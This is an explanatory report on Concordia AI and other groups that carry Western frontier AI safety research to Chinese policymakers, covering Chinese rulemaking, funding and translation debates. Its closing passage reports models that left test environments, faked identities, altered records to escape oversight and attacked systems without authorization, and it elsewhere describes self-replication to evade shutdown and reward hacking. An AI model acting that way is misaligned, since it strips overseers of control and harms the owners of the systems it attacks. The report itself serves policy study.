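# Organizations That Bring Western AI Safety Research to Chinese Policymakers

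## Chinese AI policymaking and the place of outside ideas

Bridging organizations select, translate, summarize or adapt research from one policy community for use in another. In AI policy, a few of them bring Western research on the severe risks of advanced AI to officials, standards drafters, companies and scholars in China, and report on Chinese policy to people abroad. The best known is Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. These organizations' chances of success depend on how China makes its AI rules, a process that is less top-down than many outsiders assume. Mid-level officials, professors, engineers, journalists and company lobbyists all help shape the rules, and many of them follow foreign debates.

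### What frontier AI safety covers

Frontier AI safety is work on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers worry mainly about catastrophic misuse and loss of control. An example of misuse would be a terrorist group without a trained chemist getting a model to guide it through making a nerve agent. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are together called CBRN weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, as would happen if a model copied itself onto outside servers and kept running after its operators tried to shut it down.

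In February 2024 a Chinese national standards committee advised AI providers to watch for self-replication, deception and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it set no concrete tests for them, as Ng noted in *AI Policy in China* (2024), a talk for Concordia AI. The same committee's 2025 risk framework includes a warning that terrorists could gain weapons knowledge from AI systems, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

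The emphasis still differs from the American one. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, Matt Sheehan said that people in China had long been more skeptical of the terrorist scenario. His theory, which he called half-baked, was that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorist groups than the United States does. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, disagreed. He said the Party plans for the worst more than any regime he can think of, so the gap more likely comes from assumptions about what AI adds to existing dangers. If Gewirtz is right, technical evidence from bridging organizations could change Chinese minds.

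### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", as in the safety of a bridge, and "security", as in the security of a bank. Chinese speakers rely on context to tell which is meant. When the word for "network" comes before it, for example, it means cybersecurity.

In 2018 Xi Jinping said that China must make sure AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) translates *anquan* as both "safe" and "secure". Because Xi's sentence does not specify which risks he meant, a researcher who worries about runaway systems can read it as a call to keep humans in charge, a network engineer as a demand for software that hackers cannot break, and a propaganda official as a demand for chatbots that give the Party's answers to political questions.

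In binding practice, China treats AI safety first as a political matter. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) examines standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions, sold as a supplement to the standard, treats Taiwan's democratization as a threat to national unity. When Colville asked a chatbot from the Chinese company Zhipu AI about Taiwan's democratization, it replied that no such process existed. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites newer research that found political requirements spreading through the technical standards for generative AI.

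Colville was arguing against Western analysts who had taken a December 2024 safety pledge by Chinese AI companies as a sign of convergence. He points out that ten of the 17 signatories also had input into the standards. This is good evidence of what the companies must do to stay in business, but weaker evidence of what their researchers fear, since a firm can screen for political content because the law requires it and also worry about bioweapons.

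In *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, a 2026 podcast interview with AI Proem, Sheehan called it naive to read every *anquan* as "AI safety" in the Western sense. But he also said Chinese attention to catastrophic risks had risen significantly over the previous 18 months to two years, though most of it was still talk, with no binding safeguards behind it. The risks listed in a Chinese document on AI *anquan* are a better guide to its meaning than the word itself.

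### Who makes the rules

Xi sets priorities and, as far as outsiders can tell, leaves the details to others. Sheehan found no sign in 2023 that Xi had micromanaged AI rules as he had the zero-COVID policy. Many bodies share the work below him. The descriptions of their roles that follow draw on Sheehan's research and on Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 guide to the US and Chinese systems.

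| Body | What it is | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Xi, the Politburo Standing Committee, the Central Committee | Sets direction and puts topics on the agenda for regulation |
| CAC | Internet regulator with close ties to the propaganda system | Drafts most binding AI rules and runs the algorithm registry |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Science ministry | Funds research and backs ethics principles |
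| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industry ministry | Handles industrial policy and technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning body | Has coordinated AI policy across ministries since about 2023 |
| TC260 | National cybersecurity standards committee, under the CAC | Writes AI safety standards and guidance |
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Advises regulators and tests models |
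| State-backed laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of AI and others | Research and evaluate models, and lend experts to standards work |
| University advisers | Scholars such as Xue Lan (Tsinghua) and Zhang Linghan (China University of Political Science and Law) | Advise officials and propose legal text |

The agencies leading China's AI policy have changed since 2017. As Sheehan told AI Proem, the science and industry ministries drove policy from 2017 to about 2020, when the aim was growth. The CAC then took over and issued the binding rules. Around 2023, the leadership wanted to emphasize development again and empowered the planning commission to balance the ministries, though the details are secret.

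No Chinese body combines deep knowledge of frontier models with the power to act on it. Asia Society calls this an expertise-authority gap and finds one in Washington too. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, does not fill the gap. It is a network that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. The Cyberspace Administration of China cannot rely on its own staff either. At one early meeting about algorithms, officials understood so little of the technology that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to explain it with metaphors. Officials have to get the knowledge they lack from elsewhere, which gives outside experts an opening.

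Since March 2026, TC260 has had a working group dedicated to AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the group's chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and that its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency center, a police research institute and a state security-testing center. At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. The group combines people who know the models with people who have official standing, so it is an obvious place for foreign ideas about testing to be taken up.

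### From binding rules to voluntary standards

Ng arranges China's policy instruments from hard to soft and places Party directives above them all. A directive may prompt the whole bureaucracy to act even if it doesn't bind any company. In July 2024, a major Party meeting called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The official study guide, whose editors included Xi, placed AI safety alongside biosecurity and natural disasters.

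China has no general AI law. When legislators revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, they added an article on AI that works as a policy signal and creates no new duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Two groups of legal scholars have written draft AI laws, and in spring 2026 both published proposals that stress extreme risks, including loss of control. It is unclear whether the state will use them.

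China's binding AI rules are mostly Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulations on particular uses of AI: recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022, generative AI in 2023 and AI companions in 2026. Technical standards, risk frameworks and company pledges are softer forms of governance. Provinces and cities also try out policies that the central government may later adopt nationwide.

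Calling the standards "voluntary" can be misleading. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion must file them with the CAC's algorithm registry, along with a self-assessment of their *anquan*. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) describes how the registry began as simple record-keeping but came to resemble licensing after ChatGPT, when officials started to withhold acceptance until a model satisfied them. Companies can use the standards to learn what officials will accept. A draft standard from October 2023 limited objectionable material to 4 percent of each training dataset and called for acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts.

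These numbers concern content, but Ng points out that the same process could cover other risks. If regulators came to fear AI-assisted bioweapons, they could ask developers to test for that risk in the self-assessment. A clause on frontier safety in a standard may change what Chinese companies do more than a mention of it in a speech.

### How an idea reaches an official text

The best account of the process is Sheehan's. He started from finished regulations, took them apart into terms and requirements, and traced each one backward through documents and interviews. He pictures a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world events, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" where experts and companies argue, and the bureaucracy. Ideas bounce between the layers, he cautions, and no two regulations have the same history. The rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms went roughly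 like this:

1. An event makes a problem visible. In February 2019 an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" put one actress's face on another in a television clip, and deepfakes became a national topic.
2. Regulators ask technical bodies to study it. That year the CAC had an industry alliance under CAICT's leadership set up a committee, which held workshops and drafted standards and a company pledge.
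3. The Party puts the topic on its agenda. In December 2020 the Central Committee included deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in a five-year list of legal tasks.
4. A bureau inside the CAC writes a draft. It may consult more than a hundred experts through informal exchanges, workshops and commissioned reports, and it asks some of them to draft passages themselves.
5. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, and then to the public for comment.
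6. The CAC revises the text, consults the ministries again and publishes the final version, often with co-signers. Some bring demands of their own: a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices probably came from the market regulator.

Scholars and think tanks have the best chance of being heard during the technical studies and drafting. The comment round also matters, especially to industry. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the CAC narrowed the scope of its rules on AI companions between the draft and final versions, from all human-like AI to services that offer continuous emotional interaction.

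Sheehan has one strong case of a particular outside influence on Chinese AI policy. Chinese sociologists, drawing in part on American scholarship, spent years studying how delivery apps push their couriers. A magazine exposé built on their work went viral in September 2020. Within a year, the CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms included provisions to protect such workers, and people who advised on the drafting told Sheehan that the article had prompted them.

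Sheehan's other cases are less clear. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company that owns WeChat, proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral substitute for "deepfake". State media had never used the term before. It appeared in the title of the CAC's draft in January 2022, but Sheehan could not establish how it got there. Its adoption may also have hurt Tencent, because regulators took the institute's much broader definition along with the term.

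The algorithm registry might have been influenced by New York City's directory of algorithms used by public agencies. One expert told the CAC about the directory, and the public entries in the two systems look alike. But Liu Deliang, a Chinese law professor, had called for an algorithm registry as early as 2016, and the Chinese state has long kept registers of items as varied as books and car colors. Resemblance and timing alone are weak evidence of influence. Testimony from someone who took part in the drafting is much stronger evidence, but it is rare.

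All of these cases also date from a busy period of rulemaking. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a calmer phase since then, in which many academic debates seem to have little influence on policy and the CAC works through TC260 instead of rushing out new binding rules. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that people inside the system were still pushing safety issues upward until leaders noticed, and he too was watching the standards work most closely. The two views are compatible, since outside ideas may still reach policymakers through fewer, more technical channels.

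### Two directions and their audiences

Bridging organizations make foreign research available in Chinese for officials, standards drafters, company safety teams and Chinese scholars, who need material they can use in a rule, a test or a paper. They also report Chinese developments in English for foreign governments, AI companies, researchers, funders and journalists, most of whom cannot read the originals.

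Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates only from Chinese into English in his newsletter on AI, ChinAI. Concordia AI works in both directions. Its English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, had reached its 31st brief by the end of October 2026. Ng is a named contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by experts from many countries. Asia Society calls Concordia AI the most active "Track 2 connector" between the Chinese and American safety communities. Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, meant to inform official policy.

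People abroad mostly see the English side of this work, and they can easily mistake its success for success with Chinese policymakers. A large readership in Washington is not evidence that anyone at TC260 has opened a translated paper.

Chinese institutions also read foreign work directly. According to Ding in ChinAI, a 2025 report on AI *anquan*, written by people from CAICT, its industry alliance and two ministries, cites a German study of ways to break chatbots' safeguards, an international list of software vulnerabilities and Stanford University's AI Index. Years earlier, almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, according to Sheehan. In this report, "uptake" means that a Western idea appears in a Chinese official text, standard, test or company practice. A bridging organization is only one of the ways such an idea could have got there.

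## The organizations, their legal form and their money

Most Chinese groups that study severe AI risks are at universities. Concordia AI (安远, Anyuan) is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Social enterprises usually pursue a social aim and earn at least some of their income like a business.

### Brian Tse and Concordia AI

Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a contributor profile from a Singapore conference on AI. He then worked with several Western groups. He gave a talk on how China and the West could coordinate on AI while he was a policy affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied threats to humanity's survival. He was also a senior advisor to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies,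 researchers and civil society groups. He is still an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute.

Tse also co-wrote an early guide to this kind of work, *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (Todd and Tse, 2018), which urged people in the effective altruism movement to become China specialists. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of doing good, and the movement has supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety in the West. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, the career-advice nonprofit that published the guide.

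80,000 Hours' revised guide, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, mentions an expert whom the nonprofit paid to research careers in China for several weeks. He had studied at Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, worked for J.P. Morgan in Hong Kong and an AI startup in Beijing, and done China projects with Western institutes and funders. The guide does not name him, but the description fits Tse. If it was Tse, he began by explaining China to Western organizations and later brought Western work to China.

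He now holds several positions in China too. His GovAI staff profile, *Brian Tse*, lists him as an AI governance advisor to the World AI Conference (WAIC), the state-backed event held each July in Shanghai. He also sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT leads, and advises on AI for a think tank under the China Association for Science and Technology. These positions bring him into contact with people who write standards and advise ministries, but they don't show how often those people take his advice.

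Kwan Yee Ng is the other well-known member of Concordia AI's staff. Before joining, she worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of relations with the United States. *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile from the Oxford AI governance program Oxford AIGI, lists her as a senior program manager who handles work with the United Nations, the global AI safety summits and Track II dialogues. By the fall of 2026 she was overseeing all of the organization's international safety and governance work, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026), which retells a Politico report.

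Concordia AI publishes its English newsletter and the yearly State reports for audiences abroad. It also runs a public monitor of frontier model risks and launched the monitor's second version at WAIC on July 19, 2026. It hosts a safety forum at the same conference. In October 2026 its staff briefed employees at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

Its finances are much harder to see. Tse's profiles at GovAI, SCAI and the Bush China Foundation, an American group that promotes ties with China, give no founding date, headcount, income or list of clients. The organization probably existed by February 2022, when one of its analysts gave a talk on Chinese institutions sympathetic to AI safety. The Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a startup and reports that Tse has advised "some of the world's leading AI firms and think tanks", but names none of them and does not mention fees.

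The labels other people use for Concordia AI don't establish its legal form or who funds it. "Social enterprise" describes a purpose, not a legal form. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Tse and Ng, the host Wendell Wallach introduced Concordia AI as "independent". It may well be, but readers can't judge that without knowing who funds it. Concordia AI tests models from Chinese and foreign developers and writes about both governments' policies. Fees from a developer, a grant from an American foundation and a contract with a Chinese ministry would each create a different conflict of interest, though none of this is evidence that such a conflict exists.

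### The debate over whether to translate

Some of the Westerners who knew this field best at first opposed bringing their ideas to a wide Chinese audience. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, Todd (2018) advised delaying most translation, and waiting longest with languages spoken where culture and politics differed most from the West's. He had researched effective altruism and China for a year, spoke basic Chinese and had lived in China for almost a year.

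His main worry was what he called lock-in. Articles and websites stay up for years, and first impressions are hard to change. 80,000 Hours had learned this in Britain and America, where many people still thought it was mainly about "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate, long after it had said that other careers usually do more good. A mistake could do more harm in China. The 80,000 Hours guide warned that the one-party state is often wary of nongovernmental groups that seek change from below, and that being blacklisted is a nearly irreversible setback for an organization.

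The existing translations gave Todd reason to worry. The first Chinese version of "effective altruism", 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice. It also sounded foreign and had the same ending as the names of political ideologies such as socialism. One version of "existential risk", 生存危机, differed by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. Todd thought that only people who wrote excellent Chinese and understood the ideas deeply could avoid such problems, and there were very few of them.

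He also thought the English material was a poor choice for translation. Some of it was out of date. *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction to the movement, focused on charity and global health, but Todd and his colleagues had come to care more about catastrophic risks and new technologies. He also doubted that mass outreach was a good method in any language. He roughly estimated that a highly involved person might put in ten times the effort of a casual supporter and use it ten times as well, for a hundred times the effect. He wanted the published material to be what a Chinese founder of the movement would have written. To produce it, he wanted organizers to start with personal conversations, build a community of around 100 people, test written material on them, and only then publish.

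One objection is that finding those first 100 people requires having something for them to read. Todd replied that in a survey of the movement, personal referral was the most common way people had joined and the media played a fairly small part, though he admitted that media coverage may have contributed to some referrals. The survey is also an uncertain guide to China, because its respondents had joined a movement that already had plenty of published material.

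Todd took the same position in the guide he wrote with Tse. They called for at least ten people with good knowledge of China within a few years, four of them working on AI, and for a wider network of more than 100. The revised text adds that China work needed understanding "rather than funding".

Todd was writing about a movement with its own moral outlook, so his argument applies only in part to AI safety research. An official can use a test of whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent without adopting a philosophy or giving money away, and the test is less likely to look like a foreign ideology. The worry about lock-in applies more fully. If a misleading Chinese term for loss of control gets into a standard, companies and regulators may use it for years.

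Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, agreed with part of this. By 2023 it had made around 40 grants, totaling about $950,000, to people who translated writing on AI safety, catastrophic risks and effective altruism into other languages. In *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program*, a member of its staff accepted that politics called for caution in some languages but saw no reason to keep waiting in French, Spanish or Japanese. The funder's list of priority languages included Japanese, Russian and Arabic, three of the four for which Todd had recommended the longest wait, but not the fourth, Chinese. This is weak evidence of a policy on China, since the staff member said the list was not meant to rule anything out, and a commenter made the case for Mandarin.

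The funder also ran a small test of Todd's claim that good translators had to know the ideas well. An intern had professional translators and bilingual members of the movement translate texts into Portuguese, then graded the results without knowing who had translated which. The best translations from each group were about equally good. The test is weak evidence about translation into Chinese, because it used one judge, a small sample and a language whose readers share much of the Western background.

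Translation into Chinese went ahead, slowly at first. In *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a forum post written after the 2018 guide, gpcn reported that a growing group of China specialists had supported Chinese editions of *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord. The post still advised against broad outreach. Books were the kind of material Todd had preferred, because they leave room to explain. 80,000 Hours later wrote a narrower guide, *China-related AI safety and governance*, which noted that more people had been exploring the area since 2018.

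In a later comment on his own post, Todd wrote that he had become more in favor of expansion and wished he had stressed how important new languages were. He still preferred to find a capable team of native speakers, let them build a community and then invest heavily in it. Concordia AI looks a lot like such a team, though it works on AI safety and does not recruit for effective altruism.

By 2026, Western funders could not have kept these ideas out of China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that a large Chinese financial news provider published a nearly complete translation of an essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) names volunteer projects, such as Thoughts Memo and Babel Translation, that bring safety and rationalist writing to Chinese readers. Because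 those readers will get some version of the Western arguments whatever the specialists do, Todd's case for waiting is now much weaker, while his case for skilled translators is stronger because careless versions are already circulating.

### Other organizations in the field

Concordia AI shares the field with bodies that have more official standing. CnAISDA, launched in February 2025, is the most prominent. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI.

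The 2024 Party meeting that called for oversight systems for AI safety led many observers to expect a Chinese institute that would test frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes CnAISDA, the body that emerged instead, as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Its main job was to represent China in international discussions. Foreigners can use it to find out whom to talk to in China, but a Western idea presented to CnAISDA still has to reach a member institution with a laboratory or a seat on a standards committee before it can change anything.

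At Tsinghua, Xue Lan heads the Institute for AI International Governance, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, founded the Center for International Security and Strategy. Fudan University in Shanghai has governance scholars as well as computer scientists who have tested whether AI models can copy themselves. In Beijing, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Center for Long-term AI. The Safe AI Forum is a foreign nonprofit that organizes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists.

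| Organization | Legal status | Closeness to the state | Main audience | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise; Tse's profiles do not give its registered form | Outside the state, though its founder sits on official and industry expert bodies | Chinese companies and standards experts; foreign governments, laboratories and researchers | Reports, newsletter, risk monitor, forums |
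| CnAISDA | Network of institutions | Close; some members are state bodies | Foreign governments and safety institutes | Statements and meetings |
| Tsinghua institutes | Parts of a public university | Close; senior figures advise or once served in government | Chinese officials and foreign policy experts | Policy advice, papers, unofficial dialogues |
| Fudan institutes | Parts of a public university | Close, as at any leading Chinese university | Scholars and officials | Governance papers and technical studies |
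| Zeng Yi's Beijing institutes | Research institutes | Close; Zeng also works at a state academy | Scientists, officials and UN bodies | Ethics principles, evaluations, papers |
| Safe AI Forum | Foreign nonprofit | Outside the Chinese state | Senior scientists and policy experts in several countries | International Dialogues on AI Safety |

A Tsinghua dean who finds a foreign paper persuasive can show it to an official without Concordia AI's help. Concordia AI can offer time and focus, since its staff work on frontier safety full time, while a dean also has a university institute to run. The categories also overlap. Xue spoke at Concordia AI's forum in July 2026, and so did Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs the safety working group at TC260. If an idea from the forum later appears in a standard, it will be hard to tell whether Concordia AI, the laboratory or the university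 brought it there.

### Two laws that shape the field

According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the Overseas NGO Law allows a foreign nonprofit to operate in China by either registering a representative office there or filing a temporary activity through a Chinese partner. An organization that does neither may not carry out activities in China or pay others to do so on its behalf.

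If an American foundation with no office in China wants to fund four workshops in Beijing on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, it has to find a Chinese organization willing to act as its partner and file the workshops as a temporary activity. The money goes into the partner's bank account, and the partner has to account for it separately from other funds. Because the partner puts its name to the project and handles all the money, it has good reason to refuse a topic that might cause trouble. An established university can take that risk more easily than a small, informal group of young researchers, which may not be eligible to serve as a partner.

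According to 80,000 Hours, China bars foreign nonprofits from fundraising in the country, so they can't make up the difference locally. How much these rules affect Concordia AI depends on how it is registered and where its money comes from, and its founder's profiles don't include either detail.

Chinese charities work under a different statute, the Charity Law of 2016. EconoTimes reports that legislators amended Article 4 in 2023 to state that charitable work upholds the Communist Party's leadership. The amendment gives Chinese donors and charities one more reason to choose projects that already have official approval, though it does not mention AI or forbid any particular subject. AI safety work is easier to defend on those terms than it would have been a few years ago, because Party documents now call for it. A project that criticized the government's own use of AI would be much harder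 to defend.

### Nick Corvino's claim that independent work has no money

In an essay for ChinaTalk on October 5, 2026, Nick Corvino argued that these conditions leave independent AI safety researchers in China with almost nothing to live on. EconoTimes quotes him as saying that they have "basically no money". He says philanthropy is limited and few established full-time jobs exist outside the big institutions. The rules for nonprofits and the funding arrangements push the work into universities and laboratories. A company that sells safety services can avoid the charity system, but then it depends on paying customers.

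Corvino also writes that China's modern charitable sector expanded after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and that the law regulating it is only ten years old. A donor culture that grew out of disaster relief may be slow to fund research on the risks of future AI systems, although this is a guess.

EconoTimes compared the claim with the best available donation figures, which come from a report by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the data firm Yishan Data. *Giving China 2024* estimates that Chinese social organizations and Red Cross bodies received money and goods worth 151 billion yuan in 2023. Companies gave 115.6 billion of that, or about 77 percent, and individuals gave 33.9 billion. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, roughly $2 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

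So China does not lack charitable money for science, but the research category does not separate out AI safety, and even a very small share of it would matter. One yuan in a thousand would give the field 14.6 million yuan a year, enough to pay a few dozen researchers, while one in a hundred thousand would give it 146,000 yuan, which might not pay for one. The published figures can neither confirm nor refute Corvino's claim, because they fit either share and would look the same if all the money for AI safety went to large universities. They also describe 2023 and leave out state research grants and the fees that companies pay for services.

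The distribution of research groups fits his account a little better. In its 2026 count, Concordia AI found 28 key groups in China working on frontier AI safety, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. But the count doesn't measure budgets, and researchers might gather in universities for the computers, the students or the prestige even if independent groups had plenty of money.

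In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write that they have built one of China's largest AI safety communities and that the work sorely lacks talent and resources. They now want to place staff inside Chinese AI companies to find faults in the practice tasks used to train models, since a model can learn to cheat on a badly made task. They estimate that the main Chinese companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They posted this in English on LessWrong, a forum popular with Western safety researchers, and invited donations and investment, as one would expect if money were scarce in China. But because they are raising funds, they have a reason to stress the shortage.

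By contrast, the American nonprofit Redwood Research, which investigated a breach caused by OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The grant equals nearly 2 percent of what Chinese donors gave to scientific research in 2023. A Chinese group would have trouble receiving that much from Coefficient Giving because the money would have to come through a registered office or a partner's account. In 2018, Todd and Tse's circle thought that the field needed knowledge more urgently than money. Eight years later, China has many more people with that knowledge, but if Corvino is right, few of them can make a living from it outside an institution.

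Concordia AI is the most obvious exception to his claim. It has probably lasted for more than four years, and it pays for offices in two countries, a testing platform and delegations abroad. It may have found the kind of customers that Corvino says a commercial safety group needs, or it may have donors. Until it or its backers publish its financial figures, other independent groups in China cannot tell whether they could copy it.

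## Which ideas were translated into Chinese and which were left out

In its spring 2024 State report, Concordia AI disclosed that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It did not name the companies or give the amounts, but it stated that no government or political group funded it and that none of the fees related to the report. These customers probably influence which Western ideas are translated into Chinese. A company that pays for safety advice wants to know how to test a model or what to write in a safety policy, and has little reason to pay for an essay on whether AI companies are becoming too powerful.

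Tse told Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* (October 2025) that Concordia AI takes part in national standards committees, advises government bodies, helps AI companies write safety frameworks, and organizes dialogue between countries. For committee members and company engineers, a Chinese report on the points that matter to Chinese developers is more useful than a full translation of a foreign paper.

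Concordia AI has written or co-written reports on best practices for frontier AI safety, responsible open-sourcing of AI models, and AI in the life sciences. It also has a WeChat account and organized what it calls China's first fellowship in AI safety and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. This work and the Chinese editions of Russell's and Ord's books make up much of the deliberate effort to bring ideas about frontier AI safety into Chinese.

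Technical researchers need bridging organizations less than officials and managers, who are less likely to read a technical paper in English. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Nathan Labenz describes a two-week visit to China in July 2026 that included the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua. Researchers there showed slides with the logos of METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and other Western groups whose work had inspired theirs. Labenz also learned that a big Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to produce a daily report on the American safety debate.

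### The Western agenda, item by item

The table lists the main items on the Western agenda and what Concordia AI has done with each. The evidence comes from the subjects of Concordia AI's reports and tests, Tse's interview, and the titles of the posts in its English newsletter between May and October 2026. A subject's absence from published work does not prove that Concordia AI avoids it, since staff may raise it in a closed meeting or on WeChat, or leave it to people who know it better.

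| Western agenda item | How far Concordia AI carried it | Form it took |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Far, for biology and chemistry | Model tests; a report on the life sciences |
| Cyber misuse | Far | Model tests |
| Loss of control | Far | Model tests; newsletter coverage |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Far | Its own testing platform; talks by foreign experts |
| Company risk frameworks | Far | A report on best practices; a framework written with Shanghai AI Laboratory |
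| Open-weight release | Carried with a change | Advice on how to release models responsibly |
| Emergency response | Partly | A proposed area for international cooperation |
| Export controls | Discussed, not promoted | An interview and newsletter analysis, both in English |
| Pausing or slowing development | Discussed, not promoted | Newsletter coverage in English |
| AI timelines | Little | Tse describes them as a minor concern in China |
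| Compute controls | No sign | In none of the titles |
| Concentration of power | No sign | In none of the titles |
| Surveillance | No sign | In none of the titles |

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Misuse was probably the easiest idea to bring to China, since no government wants terrorists to have nerve agents. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced Western readers to Concordia AI's public risk monitor, which initially covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The monitor left out the radiological and nuclear parts of CBRN.

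In its review of 2024, Concordia AI noted that Chinese and Western experts had begun their first dialogues on AI and biological security that year, and that it had pointed out the lack of such talks in an earlier survey. This gap may also have prompted Concordia AI's work on the life sciences, although others were noticing it too.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has since published on similar topics in Chinese. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (鲁、肖, 2026) wrote six essays for *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a report for policymakers and scholars on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminal gangs and other non-state groups. The report grew out of talks in Munich in February 2026 with two foreign organizations, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. One essay examines how terrorists might misuse highly capable language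 models, another looks at domestic ways to lower the risk, and a third asks whether China and the United States can contain it together. Xiao Qian's essay is partly about how perceptions of the danger differ, the subject on which Sheehan and Gewirtz disagreed. CISS returned to biology in August with *AI × Bio* (2026), an English article on how to speed up discovery without increasing risk.

Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026) published another Chinese text, an account of the fifth International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in London in April 2026. It is headed *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤*, after three of the scientists involved. They and their colleagues signed a statement urging governments to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could master some state-level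 cyberattack methods within a year. The Safe AI Forum and an Oxford institute, not Concordia AI, organized the meeting.

The idea that people could lose control of AI met more doubt. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarizes a report in which CAICT ranked loss of control of a very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority but called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. CAICT also compared Chinese and foreign safety tests and found that foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers concentrate on whether models obey domestic laws, policies and values. An organization that brings loss-of-control tests to China is therefore adding them to a testing system that officials built mainly for other purposes.

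By October 2026, Hu Naying, deputy director of the safety governance department at CAICT's AI institute, was treating a related problem as urgent. In the Xinhua commentary *AI越界警示* (2026; roughly, "a warning about AI crossing the line"), Hu cited foreign companies' reports of models that had left their test environments and entered real systems. Some had faked identities or altered records to escape oversight. CAICT repeated some of these tests and found that certain frontier models, under particular conditions, attacked real systems without authorization. Hu cautioned that the incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious.

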